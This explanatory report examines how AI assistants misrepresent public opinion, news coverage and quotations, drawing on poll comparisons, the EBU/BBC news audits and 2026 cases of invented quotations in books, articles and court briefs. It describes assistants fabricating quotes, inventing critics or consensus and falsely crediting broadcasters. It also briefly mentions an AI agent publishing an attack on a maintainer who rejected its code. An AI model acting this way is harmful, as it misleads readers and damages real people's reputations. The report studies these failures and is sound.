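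A recent poll is a much better guide to public opinion than a model's unaided estimate. For 44 questions that a pollster repeated within five weeks, the earlier result was as informative as a sample of 286 respondents, while the models' unaided estimates were as informative as samples of 18 to 86. A chatbot that can search should look for a recent poll before it writes "most people believe".

Evidence on expert consensus is much thinner. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) had models answer security surveys as if they were experts. The models agreed little with each other, and the human experts didn't share a single consensus either. The researchers advised against using models to replace individual experts' judgement. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) is more optimistic, but it covers the special case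 where a sudden event makes it too late to ask experts what they thought beforehand.

Both papers are about using models in place of experts, so they don't show whether a model can accurately report what share of experts agree. Researchers could test that by applying Bang and colleagues' method to published surveys of economists or doctors. Until they do, we have little reason to assume that a model's claim that "most experts agree" is as reliable as its claims about the American public, which pollsters survey far more often.

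### A poll that finds 47%

Suppose a model writes, "Most people think mayors have too much power over planning." In a national poll on that exact question, 47% of about 1,060 randomly chosen adults agree, 37% disagree and 16% aren't sure. The margin of error is 3 points, so the share who agree is probably between 44% and 50%.

| Wording | Does the poll support it? |
|---|---|
| Most people think so. | No. The best estimate is below half. |
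| Most people disagree. | No. Only 37% do. |
| About half of people think so. | Yes. |
| More people agree than disagree. | Yes. The lead is 10 points, with a margin of about 5.5. |
| Most people with an opinion agree. | Yes. The share is 47 out of 84, or 56%, with a margin of about 3. |
| In a national poll, 47% agreed. | Yes, and a reader can look it up. |

The poll doesn't quite prove the model's sentence false. If exactly half the population agreed, a poll of this size would find 47% or less about one time in 40, so a bare majority is unlikely but possible. The sentence is still unsupported, and a model that had been given this poll should have used one of the last four wordings.

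The fifth wording shows how easily a plurality can be misreported as a majority. If a model leaves out the people who aren't sure, agreement rises from 47% to 56%. Simulated respondents could produce a similar error because they rarely express uncertainty. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) cites a comparison in which 16% of people chose "not sure" on opinion questions that offered it, but only 4% of synthetic respondents did. If the unsure group in the planning poll shrank to 4% and the others kept the same proportions, 54% would appear to agree.

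A model that hadn't seen the poll could easily get the majority wrong. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates on the new polls were as accurate as a poll of 49 people, and an estimate of this poll with that accuracy would be above 50% about one time in three.

### People misjudge each other too

People are often badly wrong about what others think. Psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when many members of a group misjudge the group's views, which can happen when people keep their opinions to themselves. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) cites a survey in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to help address climate change, but people believed that only 43% were.

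People can misjudge their political opponents by just as much. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) asked American Democrats and Republicans to predict how much a typical supporter of the other party favoured political violence and undemocratic practices. On average, participants overestimated this support on every question. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) asked 500 partisans about environmental attitudes. Democrats thought the average Republican opposed green products, but Republicans were moderately supportive. A chatbot playing a Republican reflected Republicans' actual attitudes much more accurately than Democrats' beliefs did.

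A model's claim about public opinion can be unreliable and still be more accurate than a reader's own guess, but models don't always do better than people. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked older models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, to place the two main American parties on scales for issues such as health insurance. The models generally exaggerated the parties' positions more than human respondents did.

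The "true" positions in that study were the averages of where each party's supporters placed themselves. A party can be more extreme than its average supporter, so some of the apparent exaggeration may be accurate. But this doesn't explain why the models gave more extreme answers than people who answered the same question.

Models might also repeat human misjudgements of public opinion, because they learn about opinion largely from what people say in public. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) illustrates how this could happen. It describes group discussions among AI agents in which 80% privately opposed a policy but many went along with it in public. Afterwards, dissenting GPT-4o-mini agents estimated private opposition at 66% on average, and GPT-4o agents at 49%. The paper reports 42% for Kimi-K2.7, but also reports that only 0.1% of Kimi-K2.7 agents estimated it at below 50%, so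 at least one of those figures must be wrong.

A model has to distinguish how many people hold a view from how many people think others hold it. Powdthavee and Geiger tested how well four models from 2024 and 2025 could estimate people's guesses about what others believe. Given only a country's name, the models missed the public's average guess about how many people would pay for climate action by 8 to 13 points. Telling the models how many people in the country were willing to pay reduced the error to about 5 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Maverick, but raised it to 14 or 15 for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which relied too heavily on the true figure. Models made a similar error in KaBLE, answering whether a statement was true when asked whether someone believed it.

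### Estimates labelled as estimates

A model with no poll to cite could still write, "I haven't seen a poll on this, but I'd guess that about 60% of people agree." This seems legitimate. The reader can see that the number is a guess, and the model has some basis for it, since the best models' guesses are clearly better than chance. It isn't a fabricated attribution by the definition used here.

A model's estimate of public opinion also needs a margin of error. Bang and colleagues treated Claude Fable 5.2's estimates for the older surveys as if they came from polls of 23 people. The resulting 95% intervals contained 96% of the published shares, so this is a reasonable way to calculate a margin, at least on average. For an estimate of 60%, the margin is about 20 points either way. An estimate would have to reach about 69% to support a confident claim about "most people". On the new polls, where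 the model's estimates were worth 49 respondents, it would have to reach about 64%.

Even these margins hold only for questions similar to ones that pollsters ask, so they are little help in estimating what the residents of Port Ellery think of Ilse Varden. They also wouldn't justify writing "critics have accused her", which is a claim about something people did.

When people repeat a simulated estimate of public opinion, they can leave out the label that says it was simulated. The news site Axios reported that a majority of people trusted their doctors and nurses, according to a guest essay that DPEX Network republished as *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling*. The finding came from a computer simulation by Aaru, an AI company, and involved no human respondents. Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* reports that Axios later added a note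 that Aaru is an AI simulation firm. The finding may well be true, but readers of the original article could not tell that it was simulated.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Code of Ethics* (2026) states that words like "poll" and "survey" imply human respondents, and it requires researchers to identify any cases that AI created. AAPOR's summary of the changes also calls for reporting how many human responses an estimate is based on. A chatbot's unaided guess about a question nobody has polled is based on none. Readers can't tell this from "Most people believe", while "I'd guess that most people believe" at least hints at it.

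## Audits of AI assistants that answer news questions

A chatbot that can search the web can look up what a newspaper reported instead of guessing. Auditors check whether it describes the coverage accurately by asking it questions like those the public asks, saving the answers and comparing them with the sources.

The largest audit of answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters such as the BBC and Germany's ZDF. The BBC led the study, with 22 broadcasters from 18 countries working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Some broadcasters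 added questions about local stories, which brought the total to 3,062 answers.

The broadcasters had 271 of their journalists judge the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated accuracy, sourcing and several other qualities, and were told to call a problem "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader or had a similarly serious effect. Most of the published figures cover the 2,709 answers to the 30 shared questions.

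### What the 45% counts

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by accuracy problems (20%). In its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU described this result as assistants misrepresenting news content 45% of the time.

That description is too strong, because an answer counts towards the 45% even if its only fault is that it has no links or too little context. A narrower figure in the report fits the description better. Of the answers that referred to the broadcaster's own reporting, 15% misrepresented it with a significant inaccuracy.

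Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with 30 to 37% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with a significant problem would fall to about 34%, and the share with a significant sourcing problem would fall from 31% to 18%.

### Quotations and opinions

Two of the journalists' ratings directly concerned attributed claims: whether quotations matched the cited source and named the right speaker, and whether the answer made clear what was opinion and whose opinion it was. The table gives the results, with percentages calculated from the report's counts.

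| Assistant | Answers with a quotation | Significant quotation problem | Any quotation problem | Significant problem with opinion, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 190 | 8 (4%) | 51 (27%) | 6% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 33 (11%) | 113 (36%) | 6% |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 28 (11%) | 93 (35%) | 8% |
| Gemini | 290 | 59 (20%) | 162 (56%) | 6% |
| All four | 1,053 | 128 (12%) | 419 (40%) | 6% |

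The 12% is a share of the answers that contained a quotation. Most answers did not contain one, so the share of all answers is 5%.

Some of the 128 answers contained made-up material. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's bin collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity's answer included a "Key Quotes" section. One quote was attributed to a city council spokesperson, but the BBC couldn't find it in the cited article or anywhere else. Another altered a union leader's real remark, changing "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".

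Other quotations had a likely source. ChatGPT wrote that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had called American tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had actually said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Radio-Canada's journalist noted that several news outlets had paraphrased him as denouncing a "stupid" trade war, and thought ChatGPT had probably taken the phrase from them.

The report doesn't show how many of the 128 answers contained invented quotations rather than altered or misattributed ones. The 40% figure for any problem is even harder to interpret, because some of the minor problems may be differences in translation. Most of the broadcasters don't work in English, and two faithful translations of the same remark can use different words.

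The 6% for opinions also combines different errors. One is presenting an opinion as fact, without attribution. Copilot did this with a Czech politician's view, given in an interview, that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Another is crediting an opinion to whoever reported it. Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT and other news sources" argue that Orbán has undermined Hungary's democratic institutions. The critics were real, but SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, had reported on protests against his government and objected that it had never criticised him itself.

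### "According to" a broadcaster, with no article to show for it

The most common attribution problem in the study, which is not shown in the table, was that assistants credited a claim to the broadcaster with a phrase like "according to Radio France" but linked to a different organisation's page or to nothing. Journalists noted this in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's.

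CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, asked Gemini how the recent Los Angeles fires had started. Gemini answered that "CBC News emphasizes" the role of human-caused climate change, and cited five sources, none from CBC. CBC's journalists found the statements in their coverage only in interviews with experts. In an answer about bird flu, Gemini described an "expert consensus from the BBC News and other health authorities", which wrongly implies that the BBC is a health authority.

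Sometimes a source exists but is hard to trace. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini credited part of its answer to a Wikipedia page. That page attributed the same claim to "some media outlets" and cited a *Le Monde* article behind a paywall, so a reader would need a subscription to find out who had made the accusation.

When Georgia's public broadcaster asked Perplexity the same question, the assistant found nothing about the salute on the broadcaster's website, 1tv.ge. It still concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". The lack of coverage was not evidence that the broadcaster had denied the salute.

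Gemini's 54% probably overstates how often it did this in ordinary use. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have written that it was using CBC's reporting because each question began by asking it to. Few people begin their questions that way. But the result shows that asking a model to use a source can easily lead it to cite that source without basis, much as asking it for controversies can lead it to invent them.

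### The toolkit's classes of quotation error

The EBU and the BBC also published a classification of the errors that the journalists found, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). It has four classes for quotations:

- **Fabricated quotes** are complete inventions, such as the remark by the Birmingham council spokesperson.
- **Altered quotes** only partly match what the person said, such as Trudeau's "stupid trade war".
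- **Inaccurate or misleading speaker attribution** means naming the wrong speaker or describing the right one misleadingly. ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with a remark by Ukraine's economy minister. Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that he was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance.
- **Inappropriate signposting** means presenting someone's exact words without marking them as a quotation. Here the words are accurate, but readers will take them for the assistant's own.

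These classes work well because quotation marks indicate someone's exact words, which can be checked against a source. The toolkit is much less clear about invented views that the assistant reports without quotation marks. It covers them if the answer cites an article that doesn't support the claim, or credits a named organisation without a link. In other cases, the nearest class doesn't describe the main problem. The table uses the earlier examples about Ilse Varden and assumes that the answer cites nothing.

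| Invented claim | Nearest class in the toolkit | What the class misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reyes said the mayor is too close to developers. | Misleading or incorrect attribution of opinion | It is mainly for real opinions that the assistant credits to the wrong person or misdescribes. |
| Critics have accused her of favouring developers. | The same class, which includes vague attribution | The claim is equally vague whether or not the critics exist. |
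| Most planning experts consider her policy a mistake. | Omitting a significant viewpoint, which includes implying a false consensus | It treats the error as a missing minority, when the majority is what the assistant made up. |

There is also a general class for fabricated facts, but it requires a conflict with known facts, which invented critics rarely create.

The study put similar claims in different categories. Copilot wrote that Orbán's leadership style "has sparked significant debate in Europe", which the toolkit lists as an answer without sources. ChatGPT wrote that Trump's tariffs had "drawn fierce criticism both domestically and internationally", which the main report treats as editorialising. Gemini credited a view on climate change to "many experts", which the report lists under unverifiable sourcing. All three claims may well be true. But nobody counted claims of this kind, so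 the study doesn't show how often assistants invent critics or a consensus. The Georgian broadcaster's journalists listed "fabricated or assumed consensus" among the faults they noticed in ChatGPT and Gemini, but didn't give a number.

A future audit could fix this by having the journalists also record on their form, for each claim about what people think, whether they can find anyone who said it.

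### Changes since the BBC's first round

The EBU study grew out of a smaller one by the BBC alone, which Elliott (2025) describes in *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*. The BBC tested the same four assistants in December 2024. In one fabricated attribution, reported in Research Live's *BBC research finds 'significant issues' over accuracy of AI responses*, Gemini wrote that the NHS, Britain's health service, recommends that smokers who want to quit use methods other than vaping. The NHS does recommend vaping as a way to quit.

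The fairest comparison uses only the BBC's own ratings, which cover 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the second:

- Answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%.
- Answers that failed to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%.
- Answers with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. A drop of this size would appear by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed.

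The drop in opinion errors is too large to be chance, but the questions may have become easier. The questions in the second round had to suit 22 broadcasters, so the organisers chose them further in advance and included fewer fast-moving stories. But the second round used free products, while the first used paid versions of at least some of them. ChatGPT ran on the same model, GPT-4o, in both rounds, and its accuracy didn't improve.

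Quotations are the one thing that can't be compared. In the first round, 13% of the quotations that assistants took from BBC articles were altered or absent from the article. That looks almost the same as the later 12%, but the first figure is a share of quotations and the second a share of answers. If a typical answer has three quotations, and each has a 13% chance of being wrong, the share of answers with at least one wrong quotation is

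$$1 - 0.87^3 \approx 34\%$$

The first round also included every alteration, whereas the 12% figure includes only significant ones. The assistants could have improved a lot or not at all, depending on how many quotations each answer had and how serious the errors were.

### Broadcasters as judges

The broadcasters weren't neutral. They want AI companies to credit and link to their work, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright. The EBU has also used the study in a campaign to get AI companies to stop distorting news, which it promotes in *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT*, a notice from the publishers' association FIPP. Journalists who see their employer's name on a claim it never made also have reason to judge the answer harshly.

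How much this matters depends on what is being rated. A broadcaster is the best judge of whether a sentence appears in its own article, and outsiders can repeat the check. Whether an answer separates opinion from fact clearly enough is more a matter of editorial taste.

The variation between broadcasters supports this distinction. Each set of ratings included an average of about 46 answers with quotations. If every broadcaster had the same true rate of 12%, chance alone would spread their results from roughly 2% to 22%, and the actual range was 2% to 25%. For opinions, the average set had 118 answers, and chance would produce a range of about 2% to 11%, but the actual range was 1% to 17%. So there's little sign that broadcasters differed on quotations, but at least one had a much higher rate for opinions, either because its journalists were stricter or because the assistants did worse in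 its language.

The report doesn't say how often two journalists agreed when judging the same answer, which would be useful to know because NewsBench's fact-checkers often disagreed. Project teams rechecked every problem that a journalist had called significant, but the report doesn't describe any recheck of the answers that passed. Rechecking only the flagged problems would remove false alarms but wouldn't catch errors the journalists had missed.

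Other features of the design made the assistants' task easier than usual. The organisers chose questions that most of the broadcasters had already covered. Many broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites lifted the blocks for the study. An assistant has fewer sources to draw on when someone asks about a small-town mayor or a story on a blocked site.

The mix of questions also affects the results. 40% of the answers about whether Orbán is a dictator had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. The Orbán question is hard to answer without reporting people's opinions, while the World Cup question doesn't involve any. A study with more questions like the one about Orbán would have found more attribution errors.

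Neither the report nor the press release includes a reply from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google or Perplexity. The closest the report comes is quoting a passage from an OpenAI paper by Kalai and colleagues on why models guess. The assistants in the study declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

### Audits in 2026

The models behind these assistants have changed several times since June 2025. The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat with 2026 models seems to have appeared, and more recent audits have measured other things. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still relying on the October 2025 figures at a United Nations side event in July 2026.

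The most encouraging result comes from Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. In February 2026 they gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details, such as exact quotations, figures and names, in stories the BBC had published the same day. Four chatbots answered more than 90% correctly, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6%, while GPT-5 got 85%.

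Choosing the right quotation from five options is much easier than writing an answer without inventing a quotation. When the researchers removed the options for one day's questions, accuracy fell by 11 to 13% for the best systems. More than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot hadn't found the right page, and chatbots that had found it almost always got the detail right. This fits the earlier finding that larger models accurately copy quotations from documents they are given. These results suggest that recent chatbots are most likely to get a quotation wrong when their search fails and they answer anyway.

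Suzgun and colleagues also slipped small false details into questions about real events. Chatbots that had scored 88 to 96% on ordinary questions scored 19 to 70% on these, and the one misled most often accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

A test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, seems to point the other way. They asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot caught that error. The chatbots mostly debunked the other stories too, although the AI summaries above search results did worse, as Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*.

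The two results are probably compatible. A chatbot can find news reports and fact-checks about propaganda concerning a famous monastery, but nobody has published a correction of a detail that a researcher has just made up. An invented scandal about a small-town mayor is more like the made-up detail.

Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes several more audits of false claims and extremism:

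- In NewsGuard's regular test of 11 chatbots, they repeated false claims more than 28% of the time.
- Factiverse, a Norwegian fact-checking company, asked nine models about the 2011 terrorist attacks in Norway. They got the facts right and rejected the violence, but some answers then made the attacker's ideology sound respectable.
- The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state.

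None of these figures measures how often AI assistants fabricate attributions. An answer that cites a Russian state outlet may report exactly what the outlet said. A chatbot that rejects a false story by writing "experts have widely debunked this" would do well in NewsGuard's test even if no expert had commented on it.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report in a planned series, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Repeating questions can show whether a chatbot's claims about other people's views change from day to day, which is a warning sign that the chatbot is guessing. Full Fact found that the models were inconsistent in how openly they credited claims to sources. Many people have strong views on the topics covered, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, so later reports could also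 check whether the critics and supporters mentioned in the answers exist.

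## Invented quotations in published work

In 2026, invented quotations turned up in books, news stories and court briefs prepared with the help of chatbots. People who use a chatbot for such work are mostly trying to finish it, unlike auditors, who read a chatbot's answers to find mistakes. The people involved have explained some of these cases in enough detail to show which checks failed.

### Twenty-six quotations in *The Future of Truth*

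Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a nonfiction book about how AI affects truth, came out in May 2026. A week later, The New York Times reported in *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* that the parts of the book it had reviewed contained more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations. The Times had asked four of the people quoted whether the words were theirs.

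| Person quoted | What the book credited to them | What they told the Times |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | A passage comparing an advanced language model to a mirror | Swisher never said it. |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two remarks about emotion and truth, supposedly from *How Emotions Are Made* | Neither is in that book, and both are wrong. |
| Meredith Broussard, New York University professor | A line supposedly from *Artificial Unintelligence* | The words are real, but come from a 2023 radio interview. |
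| Lee McIntyre, Boston University research fellow | A two-part quotation about the strategic use of falsehood | The second part isn't verbatim, though the idea fits McIntyre's work. |

Some of these errors mislead much more than others. Someone who looked for Broussard's line in the book wouldn't find it and might wrongly conclude that Broussard never said it. McIntyre's quotation was altered but keeps roughly the right meaning. The quotations attributed to Barrett are the worst of the four, because they express ideas that Barrett rejects. Barrett told the Times that emotions aren't reactions, and that there are no "emotional signals" as such, only signals that the brain gives an emotional meaning.

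In October, Rosenbaum (2026) reported in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that a total of 26 quotations in the book didn't hold up. The book has more than 400 citations and had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine the language, and disclosed this in the acknowledgments.

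The editing caught some of the AI's errors, such as web addresses that led nowhere, false reference numbers for papers, and quotations with no source. Rosenbaum says that errors like these were easy to spot, while some that read cleanly got through. One would expect this from editors who query whatever looks odd, because a smooth quotation from a well-known journalist, on a subject that journalist often writes about, doesn't stand out.

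Rosenbaum also believes that AI "fixed" some quotations during the 15 months of editing. If so, the timing of the checks matters, because an editor can compare a quotation with its source and approve it in the first round, and a chatbot can then change it when someone asks for a smoother paragraph. That change would be easy to miss among thousands of tracked changes. This explanation fits McIntyre's half-real quotation well, but it fits Broussard's less well because polishing a sentence doesn't usually change its cited source from a radio interview to a book.

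Checking a small sample wouldn't reliably have caught the problem either. Suppose a book has 400 quotations and 26 of them are wrong. An editor who checks ten at random will find nothing wrong about half the time, and would have to check more than 40 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. (Rosenbaum's 400 citations aren't all quotations, so these numbers are only illustrative.)

The October article also has a smaller attribution problem. Rosenbaum asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply as a quotation credited to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The credit names the chatbot, but a chatbot's answer about what its developer thinks is still a claim about someone else's views, and it needs a statement from the company to support it.

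### Summaries printed as quotations

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain popular plotting software. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an account that he identified as an AI agent, and the account had then published a post attacking him. The story attributed the sentence "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace" to Shambaugh's blog. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the sentence wasn't in the blog and that Shambaugh hadn't spoken to Ars Technica.

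Benj Edwards, one of the story's two authors, took full responsibility. According to Harrison Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, Edwards was working from bed with a fever and tried an experimental AI tool that was supposed to extract exact passages from the blog. When it didn't work, he asked ChatGPT to help find out why. At some point in that exchange he ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which he mistook for a direct quotation.

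Ars Technica already had a rule against publishing AI-generated material unless it was labelled and used for demonstration. The rule didn't prevent the mistake because Edwards didn't think he was publishing any. The story linked to the blog, and searching there for the quoted sentence would have exposed the mistake in seconds. Aftermath reports that readers noticed before the site pulled the story. Shambaugh added a denial to the blog. The editor-in-chief apologised and said that a review of recent work had found no other cases, and Edwards lost his job.

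The New York Times made a similar mistake two months later, in a story about Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister. It quoted the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, using words from an AI-generated summary of his views, according to *AI journalism mistakes*, a running list of such incidents kept by the trade publication Press Gazette (Tobitt, 2026). The day after publication, a reader who had searched Poilievre's speeches from March publicly asked the reporter where the remark came from. The paper published a correction 16 days later, acknowledging that the reporter should have checked the AI tool's output.

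Both summaries may have been fair. If the reporters had written "Poilievre has argued that..." or "Shambaugh worries that...", there might have been nothing to correct. But each reporter had lost track of whether the text was a copy or a summary, and nothing in the text showed which it was. Large models copy accurately when given a document and asked for exact quotations, as the tests with medical guidelines found, so this kind of error probably comes as much from how people use the tools as from the models.

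### A quotation turned into a paraphrase

A Delaware lawsuit shows the opposite change. *Leiske v. Kidd* is a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a letter to the lawyers from the judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, sets out what happened in January:

- On 22 January the plaintiffs filed a brief.
- On 27 January the defendants told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law.
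- On 28 January the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the brief and hadn't verified the citations. He filed a corrected version. It removed the quotation marks around the erroneous statements of law, but left the inaccurate descriptions in place.
- On 29 January, after the defendants had listed the remaining errors, he replied that the cited authorities were real and supported his arguments. He also complained that the other side should have discussed the errors with him before going to the court.

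As one example of what remained, Will notes that the corrected brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real 2002 decision, for the principle that Delaware courts recognise that fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act in another's interests) almost always have a financial stake aligned with the entities they serve. The decision is about using corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't state this principle.

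Deleting quotation marks makes a claim like this harder to refute:

| Form of the claim | What the other side has to do |
|---|---|
| A sentence in quotation marks, credited to *Perconti* | Search the decision for the sentence. |
| The same sentence without quotation marks, still credited to *Perconti* | Read the whole decision and argue that nothing in it amounts to the principle. |
| "Delaware courts recognize" the principle, with no decision cited | Search Delaware's case law and argue about what counts as recognition. |

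The result of the second check can be disputed, so the plaintiffs' lawyer could still insist that his authorities supported him. The corrected brief fell between the last two forms because it credited the principle to Delaware's courts in general and cited one decision.

Removing the quotation marks can be an honest way to correct an invented quotation. McIntyre told the Times that, without them, the disputed phrase would have been an acceptable description of his work. Removing them didn't fix the *Perconti* claim, because the court hadn't expressed the idea in any words. Someone correcting an invented quotation therefore has to check what the source supports, which the lawyer didn't do.

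*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what was known by the court's ruling in November. The firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, had a policy that should have prevented this, requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy. More than 200 employees had completed training in AI ethics, and Richard Rollo, who signed the brief, chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. He drafted and condensed arguments with Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm was still piloting. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking the citations after their review.

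Will ordered Rollo to pay the court $2,500. She spared the firm a penalty because of its policy and training. A New York bill introduced the same month would make it misconduct for a judge to rely knowingly or recklessly on fabricated legal authority. Brinsa notes that the bill covers materially false descriptions of real decisions as well as decisions that don't exist. The *Perconti* claim misdescribed a real decision, so a ban only on invented cases would not have covered it.

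How false text got into a document is often the least certain part of a case, because the explanation comes from the person responsible. In his first letter to the court, Rollo blamed an oversight in the paralegal's review, and he accepted full responsibility only later. Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor who told a court that he had mistakenly filed a draft containing fabricated quotations. Justice Department investigators found that he had knowingly concealed his use of AI. Rosenbaum and Edwards both admitted fault and gave plausible explanations, but nobody has published the chats that would confirm their accounts.

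### Experts who didn't exist

In the cases so far, the people or courts quoted were real. In spring 2026 a site called News-USA Today quoted five supposed experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American nonprofit that campaigns for digital rights. They were named as Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. EFF has no employees by those names, as EFF's Josh Richman wrote in a June post republished on Techdirt's *hallucinations* page. One of the articles was about an Alabama family whose son was missing in Japan, and another about a 3D model of someone's favourite character.

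EFF tried the contacts listed on the site and got no answer. The site then published another article quoting an executive director whom EFF doesn't have either. The site promises reporting "grounded in verifiable sources and public documents", but it issued no correction, and there was no sign that anyone had checked anything before publication.

Nobody has shown that a language model wrote these articles, and Richman's post allows that someone may have made up the quotations without AI. The names are weak evidence of AI use. In the experiment on recognising AI text described earlier, two older models used the name Emily or Sarah in most of their news articles, and one of the invented experts here is a Sarah.

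An invented expert at a real organisation is easy to expose by emailing the organisation, but harder to notice than a false quotation from someone famous. Swisher's friends and readers might recognise that a sentence doesn't sound like her, but they have no real statements by Mikko Kopponen to compare a quotation with. If the site had written "digital rights advocates say" instead of naming EFF, EFF would have had no claim about itself to deny.

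### Which inventions come to light

According to Rosenbaum, the Times reporter first asked for the source of a quotation from an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The reporter couldn't have asked everyone who had ever worked at DARPA, and the published article doesn't mention the researcher. It relies on four other people who could be asked, all of whom answered.

Known cases are therefore a skewed sample. As a hypothetical example, suppose that published texts contain 1,000 attributions fabricated by AI models, of which 200 name a source and 800 credit unnamed "critics" or "experts". If one in ten of the named attributions is discovered and one in a thousand of the unnamed ones, the public will hear of about 21 cases, 20 of which name a source. People who relied on news reports would conclude that fabricated attributions almost always name a source, although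 80% of those in this example do not.

(There is one large exception. If invented "critics" accuse a real person of a crime, that person has every reason to complain, whoever the critics are supposed to be.)

Other factors affect which cases become known. In court, the opposing side has a strong incentive to check every citation, and the filings leave a record. Reporters also like irony, so a false quotation in a book about truth or a story about an AI agent makes a better news item than one in a trade magazine. Errors involving unnamed people may surface only if someone inside the newsroom notices them. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the newspaper chain McClatchy changed an article made with its AI tool because an editor thought it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement, something readers could not have checked.

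A list of incidents can't show how common invented quotations are or whether they are becoming rarer. Press Gazette set out to record the main cases, and nobody knows how many articles written with AI had no such errors. The cases are also weak evidence about particular models. Rosenbaum named ChatGPT and Claude but didn't say which versions he used, and both changed several times while he was working on the book.

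Checking all of one writer's published work makes it possible to calculate how often it contains fabrications. After the journalist Peter Vandermeersch published a newsletter post with invented quotations attributed to eight people, a reporter named van den Bos looked into the rest of the newsletter. According to Columbia Journalism Review, 15 of its 53 posts, or 28%, contained quotations that were AI-generated or otherwise fabricated. This rate can't be applied to other writers because Vandermeersch relied heavily on AI summaries. It also covers only quotations, so a post that credited an invented opinion to "many editors" would not have been counted.

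## Invented accusations and the law of defamation

In October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a US senator, wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a family of small models that Google offers to software developers. Someone had asked, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" Gemma answered that during her 1987 campaign for the Tennessee senate, a state trooper had accused her of non-consensual acts, among other things. Blackburn wrote that there was no such trooper and no such accusation, that her campaign was in 1998, and that the news links in the answer led to error pages or unrelated articles. Google responded that it had never intended Gemma to answer the public's factual questions, and removed it from AI Studio, a website where people could try it.

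Other people and companies have sued for *defamation*, a false statement that harms someone's reputation. Their court papers often record the exact wording of a fabricated attribution and the search that produced it, though many of the details are one side's allegations.

### The answers that led to lawsuits

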